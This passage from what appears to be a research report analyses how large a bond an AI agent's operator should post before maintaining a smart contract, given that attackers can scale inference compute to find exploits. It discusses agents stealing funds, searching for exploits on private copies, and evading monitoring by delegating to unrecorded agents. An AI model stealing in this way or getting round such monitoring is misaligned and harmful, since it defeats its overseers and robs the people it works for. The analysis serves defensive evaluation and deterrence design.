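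The gain from each tenfold increase in budget may not stay constant. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving throughout that range, but the gain from each tenfold increase rose to a peak and then declined. A forecast that assumes a constant gain would be too low if made before the peak and too high if made after it.

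On software tasks, a steep curve can flatten quickly. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. A logarithmic line fitted to that gain would probably have predicted a rise of several points on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues measured a rise of 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, they measured a rise of 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens.

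If one long run stops improving as it uses more tokens, that doesn't limit the attacker, who can switch to new runs. *When Agents Slow Down* calculates that independent runs gain the same amount on its rating scale from every tenfold increase in tokens. Once a long run gains less than that, the attacker's money is better spent on new runs.

Tests with small token budgets can also miss a jump in success. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, and no curve fitted to those results would have predicted any.

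Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, gives a reason older curves may be poor guides. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have stopped improving at about the largest amount of computation they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that point. Tillman defines a model's ceiling as the multiple of that amount at which it stops improving. For example, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task that improves up to 2 million has a ceiling of 20. Outsiders usually don't know how much computation a developer used per task in training, so they can't tell how close a test came to the ceiling.

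The curve may not hold for a different scaffold either. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that the exponent in such a curve depends on the model, prompts, tools and type of task, and that researchers should measure it in the range they care about. Nobody has done this for the largest budgets. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics using 130 billion tokens, 1,300 times AISI's limit for The Last Ones. Noam Brown, who works on such teams at OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Noam Brown* (2026) that there is not yet very good science on scaling them this far.

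A forecast that is too high makes the bond larger than necessary, which is a less serious error than a low forecast that leaves the attack profitable. Extending the line past the cap is therefore safer than assuming that success stops rising there, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

### Using inference compute in place of training

An attacker who can't get the best model may be able to compensate by running a weaker one for longer. Researchers measure this trade-off in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

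The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Using ten times as much inference compute then has about the same effect as using five times as much training compute. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), gives a range of 3 to 10 times as much training compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

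This is a problem for laws that single out models by training compute, such as the EU AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord does not conclude that governments should drop the thresholds, because the most capable models probably still need a lot of training and the gains from inference often stop after a few orders of magnitude. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar view emerging among researchers, that the thresholds are useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own.

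Ord's rule implies that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute (1/0.7 ≈ 1.4). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports the same figure from newer data. It groups models by training compute and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

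However, those counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4 (a factor of 25). Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model usually does less computation per token.

The difference could matter to an attacker. Suppose an attack costs $10 with the best model, and the price per token is the same for every model.

| Training compute the attacker lacks | Cost at 25 times per order | Cost at 14 times per order |
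|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | $250 | $140 |
| 2 orders | $6,300 | $2,100 |
| 3 orders | $158,000 | $30,000 |

With a $100,000 prize, an attacker could afford to close a gap of two orders of magnitude at either rate, but a gap of three only at the lower rate.

The exchange probably doesn't hold that far. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, it works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla also found that it varies by task. He compared two open models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark. Larger models tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, and they may well have it on difficult exploits too.

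None of this evidence comes from exploit tasks, where weaker models sometimes never succeed. An evaluator should therefore test the best model an attacker could get, rather than use an exchange rate to predict that model's results from those of a weaker one.

### Testing for the attacker's budget

Several researchers want safety tests to include this extra compute. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that looks safe in a limited test may be unsafe once adversaries spend as much as is economically rational. Noam Brown proposes in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers plot performance against compute and update their preparedness frameworks (their rules for managing dangerous capabilities) to allow for realistic high-compute use. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. He notes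 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference compute.

These proposals don't include a proven way to use cheap runs to predict the results of expensive ones. AISI is working on methods but lists the problem as an open question.

Until there is one, a profit bound needs more than a success rate. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and the test's rules. For a bound on theft, the report should cover at least these items:

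| Item | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|
| Success curve | Success at each level of spending, for each target as well as on average, and the slope at the cap |
| Budget | The cap in tokens and dollars, the date of the prices, and how many runs reached the cap |
| Attempts | The number of runs on each target, and whether any run learned from an earlier one |
| Scaffold | The software, tools and time limits, and whether the agent knew its budget |
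| Feedback | Any hints, and how the agent could check an exploit |
| Refusals | The number of refused runs, with results both with and without safeguards |
| Uncertainty | An upper limit on success, allowing for runs that share targets or agents |

The date matters because Epoch AI finds that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability level falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of matching a given score on one general index fell by a median factor of 73 per year, although another way of averaging his data gives 27. If exploits follow the same trend, an attack that costs $6,300 today would cost about $230 in a year, even at the slower rate.

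*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards, because tests without safeguards show what a model could do for someone who gets around them, and tests with safeguards show whether the safeguards work. If a tester counts refusals as failed exploits, the estimate of p will be too low for an attacker who uses an open-weight model or has a verified account.

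The upper limit on the success rate matters most when no run succeeds. Suppose a tester runs an agent 50 times on a copy of the company's contract, at up to $100 a run, and gets no exploit. The 95% upper limit is then 5.8% per run. An attacker with $20,000 could make 200 such runs, and at that limit at least one would almost certainly succeed. The $5,000 test therefore can't rule out the loss of the whole $100,000, even though reporting a 0% success rate would suggest that no bond is needed.

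## Sizing a bond when the attacker chooses the compute

The size of the bond depends mainly on when the attacker has to risk it. A small bond can deter an attacker that rarely succeeds and risks the bond on every attempt. If an attacker can rehearse on a private copy first, the bond has to be nearly as large as everything the attacker could take, or larger if the theft might go undetected.

### The condition a bond has to meet

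*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) compares protecting a bank with guards alone to protecting it with guards, police and courts. With all three, a robbery is unprofitable if the cost of overcoming the guards and police, plus the probability of capture times the punishment, exceeds the value of the loot. Bitcoin in its pure form has only the equivalent of guards, because its security rests on the cost of overpowering the computers that maintain it. This is expensive because the system must pay for those computers all the time, and the cost grows in proportion to the value at risk. Budish calculates that the same protection could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less if an attacker would also lose its capital.

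An AI attacker spends money on computation to overcome the guards, and its punishment is losing the bond. Computation is so cheap that the bond has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) applies a similar condition to blockchain services whose operators put down deposits. A set of services is secure if any group able to attack it would lose more in deposits than it gained. The paper takes the profit from an attack as given. Estimating that profit is the hard part with AI attackers, and the paper calls it an important open problem.

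Several recent proposals would require bonds from AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that an agent place a bond in escrow before a high-consequence task and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system in which an agent's provider makes specific promises, such as paying only approved merchants, and deposits money to back them. A user who shows from the agent's records that it broke a promise receives a fixed payout. The paper leaves open how large the payout and the deposit should be.

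### When every attempt risks the bond

The two bond formulas below are this report's own calculations, not published results. They assume that the agent's operator cares only about money. As before, V is the prize, p is the chance of success and q is the probability that the operator loses the bond after defecting. S now stands for the bond and c for the cost of one attempt.

Rearranging the earlier inequality shows that an attempt on the live contract does not pay if

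S ≥ (pV − c) / q

Suppose each attempt to steal the company's $100,000 from the smart contract costs $10 and has a 10% chance of success. If the company catches every defection, the bond must be at least $9,990. If it catches only half, the bond must be at least $19,980.

Retrying after an unnoticed failure does not change these figures. If one attempt loses money on average, so does a series of attempts, unless the agent learns from its failures and p rises.

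Skill matters a lot in this case, so practice on similar systems raises the required bond. If the operator spends $2,000 on practice and raises p from 10% to 30%, the bond must be $27,990 if detection is certain. A company that tested only an agent without this practice would set the bond $18,000 too low.

### When the agent searches before it risks anything

A public smart contract usually allows what Heelan calls offline search. The agent pays for attempts on a private copy until one works, which costs c/p on average, and only then risks the bond. The attack does not pay if

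S ≥ (V − c/p) / q

With the same numbers, a working exploit costs $100 on average. The bond must be at least $99,900 if the company catches every defection, and at least $199,800 if it catches half of them.

The offline bond is the live bond divided by p, so the two differ more when the attacker is less skilled. The table assumes that detection is certain and each attempt costs $10.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Average cost of an exploit | Bond if every attempt risks it | Bond if the agent searches first |
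|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $90 | $90,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $990 | $99,000 |
| 10% | $100 | $9,990 | $99,900 |
| 60% | $17 | $59,990 | $99,983 |

As the cost per success falls, the offline bond approaches V/q and depends less and less on the attacker's measured skill. Raising the attacker's success rate from 10% to 60% adds $83 to the offline bond and $50,000 to the live one.

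Skill still matters at the bottom of the range, because no bond is necessary if an exploit costs more to find than the contract holds. To justify posting no bond, the company would need evidence that a search would cost over $100,000, and tests that stop after a few thousand dollars of spending cannot provide it.

A bond set by the offline formula may deter an operator from starting a search but not from using an exploit it already has. Once the search is over, the money is spent, and theft pays whenever V is greater than qS. In the row for a 0.1% chance, a $90,000 bond would make the search unprofitable, but an operator that found an exploit early would still gain $10,000 by stealing. A maintenance agent may also find an exploitable flaw during honest work, at no extra cost. V/q is therefore the safer minimum even when exploits are expensive to find.

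### A benchmark score, a success curve or the full value

A company could base the bond on a published benchmark score, on a curve of success against spending, or on the full extractable value. The table compares these options using the earlier illustrative curve, on which $10 of computation gives a 10% chance of success and each doubling of spending adds 5 percentage points. The comparison assumes that detection is certain and that the attacker chooses the most profitable spending cap.

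| Basis for the bond | Bond | Attacker's expected profit if the search itself risks the bond | Expected profit if only using an exploit risks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of 10% | $10,000 | $46,400 | $49,900 |
| Success curve | $56,400 | $0 | $21,500 |
| Full extractable value | $100,000 | No profitable attack | No profitable attack |

A benchmark score is easy to obtain and to compare between agents. Using one to size the bond makes sense when the company controls the agent's settings and the benchmark uses the same ones. For instance, the company could run the agent on its own machines with a fixed token budget and no way to copy the contract elsewhere. If the operator can choose the compute, the $10,000 bond removes little of the profit.

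The bond can instead be sized from the success curve, which accounts for the attacker's choice of compute. Without a bond, the attacker's best plan has an expected profit of $56,400, so a bond of that size cancels the profit if searching for an exploit counts as a violation and the company would detect it. This method ties up less money than a full-value bond, but it depends on extending the curve well past the measured range, and it fails if the operator can search undetected. An operator who found a working exploit would forfeit the $56,400 bond to take $100,000. Knowing this, the operator would still search for one, spending up to about $7,400.

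The company can set a full-value bond without estimating the attacker's skill, scaffold or budget, and a better model does not make the bond obsolete. It is the only one of these bonds that works for a contract anyone can copy. The company still has to estimate V and q, and V can be hard to estimate when a single flaw exposes other contracts, as one did in SCONE-bench.

### What a full-value bond costs

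The usual objection to a large bond is that the money could earn a return elsewhere. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) puts the cost of locked capital at 0.013% to 0.020% a day, based on low-risk returns on blockchains. At those rates, a $100,000 bond costs $91 to $140 for the week of maintenance, and a $10,000 bond costs $9 to $14. The difference is small for one job, though an operator that has to borrow the money would pay more.

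The cost grows with the contract. Locking up $10 million for a week would cost $9,100 to $14,000, which could easily exceed the fee for the work. Many small operators could not raise that much.

A third party can post the bond for an agent's operator in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an underwriter decides whether to cover a job, sets the premium and any collateral, and reimburses losses up to an agreed limit.

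This kind of insurance protects the company better than it deters the agent. If the operator puts up $5,000 and an insurer covers the other $95,000, the operator risks only $5,000 unless the insurer can recover the rest from the operator. The bond formulas apply to the amount the operator itself would lose.

False accusations could cost an honest operator far more than locking up capital. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the version of their system with the best detection reported violations in 7.4% of the runs that contained none. If every such error cost the operator a $100,000 bond, an honest operator would expect to lose $7,400 per job, over 50 times the weekly cost of capital. Those tests covered customer service, office work and similar tasks, so the error rate for smart-contract maintenance could be different. But an operator who posts a large bond clearly needs a way to contest a finding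 before losing the money. Bindschaedler and colleagues send claims with weak or disputed evidence to arbitration.

A large bond could also encourage theft by making honest work less profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns fees for handling other people's money and can steal it. If capital is expensive enough, a larger bond increases the temptation for the agents that handle the most money. However, in the simplified case that the paper solves exactly, a larger bond never makes an honest agent steal, so the main argument against full-value bonds is their cost.

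### Giving the agent less to steal

A company that finds a full-value bond too expensive can reduce how much the agent can take. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes capping an agent's budget according to its tier, which the agent can lose if it proves unreliable.

Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and exclude irreversible transfers and data theft from their bonds. Their system is for damage that someone can measure and repair, such as a database table an agent deleted by mistake. They recommend strict approval beforehand for actions that nobody can undo. Draining a smart contract is one such action, so by their rule the company should not rely mainly on a bond.

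The next table shows how different safeguards change the bond for the $100,000 contract. It starts from a 10% chance of success, $10 per attempt and a 50% chance of detection.

| Safeguard | What changes | Bond if every attempt risks it | Bond if the agent searches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $19,980 | $199,800 |
| $10,000 limit on withdrawals | V falls to $10,000 | $1,980 | $19,800 |
| Delay that lets the company stop half of all thefts | Half of working exploits fail | $9,980 | $99,800 |
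| Better monitoring | q rises to 80% | $12,490 | $124,900 |
| $500 charge per attempt on the live contract | c rises for live attempts only | $18,980 | $198,800 |
| Limit, delay and monitoring together | V, p and q | $613 | $6,125 |

The withdrawal limit reduces the required bond the most, because the bond shrinks almost in proportion to V. But the bond still has to cover everything the agent could take before someone notices. If nobody checks the contract for a week, a limit of $10,000 a day protects only $30,000 of the $100,000. The limit must also be in code that the agent cannot change, which may be difficult if the agent's job is to update the contract.

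When a limit turns one large theft into several small ones, the company should take the whole bond at the first offence. Shang and colleagues show why in a study of services that run AI models for customers and could secretly substitute a cheaper model. If each detected offence forfeits only a fraction of the remaining deposit, later penalties shrink while the gain from cheating stays the same. A service that loses 20% each time has about half its deposit left after three detections. A deposit large enough to deter a single offence can therefore fail to deter a long series, unless the first detected offence forfeits all of it.

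A delay gives the company time to cancel a suspicious withdrawal, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the person who reviews it. The delay may also improve detection, but the table does not include this effect.

Charging for each attempt does little in either case. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests very small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage rapid probing. An agent working on a private copy pays no tax until it uses the finished exploit. Even if every attempt were made on the live system, the charge would have to reach $9,990 per attempt to make a bond unnecessary.

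How much monitoring reduces the bond depends on how much the company can see. Hua and colleagues' system detected 63.6% of runs with violations when it used the agents' ordinary records, and 79.8% when agents also recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form. If the same rates applied to theft, the full-value bond for the $100,000 contract would fall from about $157,000 to $125,000. On customer-service tasks alone, detection rose from under 20% to about 60%. At a 20% detection rate, the same contract would need a $500,000 bond.

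Detection rates for deliberate theft may well be lower. Hua and colleagues assume that the agent cannot get around the recording, and they exclude work it delegates to an unrecorded agent. A dishonest operator could use the maintenance agent to look for a flaw and a different agent to steal the money. The company would notice the loss, but it would have to prove who took the money before it could claim the bond.

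### Bonds that stay locked for months

An operator that gets its bond back at the end of the week can wait until then to steal. Its agent could find a flaw on Tuesday, finish the job honestly, collect the bond on Friday and steal the money a month later.

Blockchains face a similar problem with deposits. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that a deposit deters an attack only if the honest participants receive proof of guilt before the attacker can cash out. The paper uses this result to justify the long wait before participants in Ethereum can withdraw their deposits. The maintenance bond should likewise stay locked after the agent's access ends, at least until someone else has checked the contract.

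Locking the $100,000 for six months would cost about $2,400 to $3,600 at Shang and colleagues' rates. The bond may also deter less over that time, because other people could find the same flaw, as a thief did within days in Xiao and colleagues' scan. If the company's money disappears months after the job, it will be harder to prove that the agent's operator was responsible, so q falls.

A bond that depends on the price of an exploit can become too small while it is locked. Suppose an exploit for the contract costs $60,000 to find today, and the company sets the bond at $40,000. If prices fell over the next six months as fast as Xiao and colleagues estimated for earlier models, the exploit would cost about $17,600 and the bond would have to be $82,400. A full-value bond would not need this adjustment.

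The value of the contract can change as well. If it holds a cryptocurrency whose price rises by half, V goes from $100,000 to $150,000, and a bond in dollars is $50,000 too small. A bond in the same cryptocurrency would rise with the price, but it would not cover new deposits into the contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues check before each action that the locked bond covers the exposure from earlier actions plus the largest payout the new one could require. The company could apply a similar rule and suspend the agent's access whenever the balance exceeds the bond.

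An operator in a long relationship also risks losing future income if caught cheating. *AME* (2026), a study of markets for generative AI, finds that this expected loss reduces the bond needed. If detection is certain and would cost the operator $30,000 in future profits, a $70,000 bond deters cheating as well as a $100,000 bond would if no future profits were at stake.

Gatta and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with this discount. An operator that can return under a new name may lose little by ruining the old one, and an agent with a better reputation attracts more money that it could steal, so in their model temptation can rise as reputation improves. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) would link every agent to a responsible person who bears the penalties. The prospect of losing future income would then be a more reliable deterrent, provided the person cannot easily return under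 another identity.

### Attackers who share compute or bonds

Attackers who pool their compute can profit from searches that would lose money for any one of them. Suppose ten contracts each hold $100,000 and share the same code, and finding a flaw in that code costs $150,000. An attacker who targets only one contract would lose money even without a bond. A group that attacks all ten spends $15,000 per contract and takes $100,000 from each. If detection is certain, each contract needs a bond of at least $85,000 to remove the group's profit.

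Adding up the group's bonds would overstate the deterrent. If ten operators share an exploit for one contract, they can attack through the member with the smallest bond and divide the money. The other nine bonds are at risk only if the company can prove that their owners took part.

An operator might also want to use one deposit to reassure several customers. Durvasula and Roughgarden describe an example in which three operators forfeit deposits worth 3 units to attack four services worth 4. If ten companies accepted the same $100,000 bond, an exploit that worked on all their contracts would bring in $1 million and cost the operator $100,000.

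*How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) also finds that the profit from a joint attack rises as services share more of their deposits. It argues that requiring the same extra margin everywhere is often inefficient, and that controlling the overlap can work better. For the maintenance contract, a separate bond for each job would remove the overlap.

A separate bond also protects against a trick that Hua and colleagues describe. If all of a provider's customers rely on one reserve, the provider could act as its own customer, make its agent break a promise, and claim compensation. It could repeat this until the reserve was empty, leaving nothing for real victims.

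No bond is large enough if the attackers control the process for confiscating it. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) show in *Too Late to Slash* that a sufficiently large coalition of blockchain operators can profit from an attack even when its deposits are much larger than the gain, because the coalition can block its own punishment. They argue that protection then has to come from an outside authority, such as a court. The maintenance company is in a similar position if the operator can bribe or control whoever judges the claim, since q is then zero.

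### Attackers who hold no bond

Anyone can study a public smart contract, and most potential thieves have not posted a bond with its owner. Their only deterrents are the cost of the search and the risk of legal punishment. If an exploit costs $100 to find and the thief does not expect to be caught, any contract that has a usable flaw and holds more than $100 is worth attacking.

If the flaw is in public code, the agent's operator can also exploit it as an outsider, from an anonymous account, and keep its bond. A bond is useful mainly against thefts that require the agent's special access, because the company has the best chance of tracing those.

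Suppose a flaw in the public code exposes $70,000 of the company's $100,000, while the agent's administrator key gives access to all of it. The operator can take $70,000 anonymously, or use the key to take $100,000 and lose its bond. If misuse of the key is certain to be discovered, a $30,000 bond is enough to remove the advantage of using it. A larger bond would not protect the other $70,000, which stays exposed to the operator and everyone else until the company fixes the flaw or moves the money.
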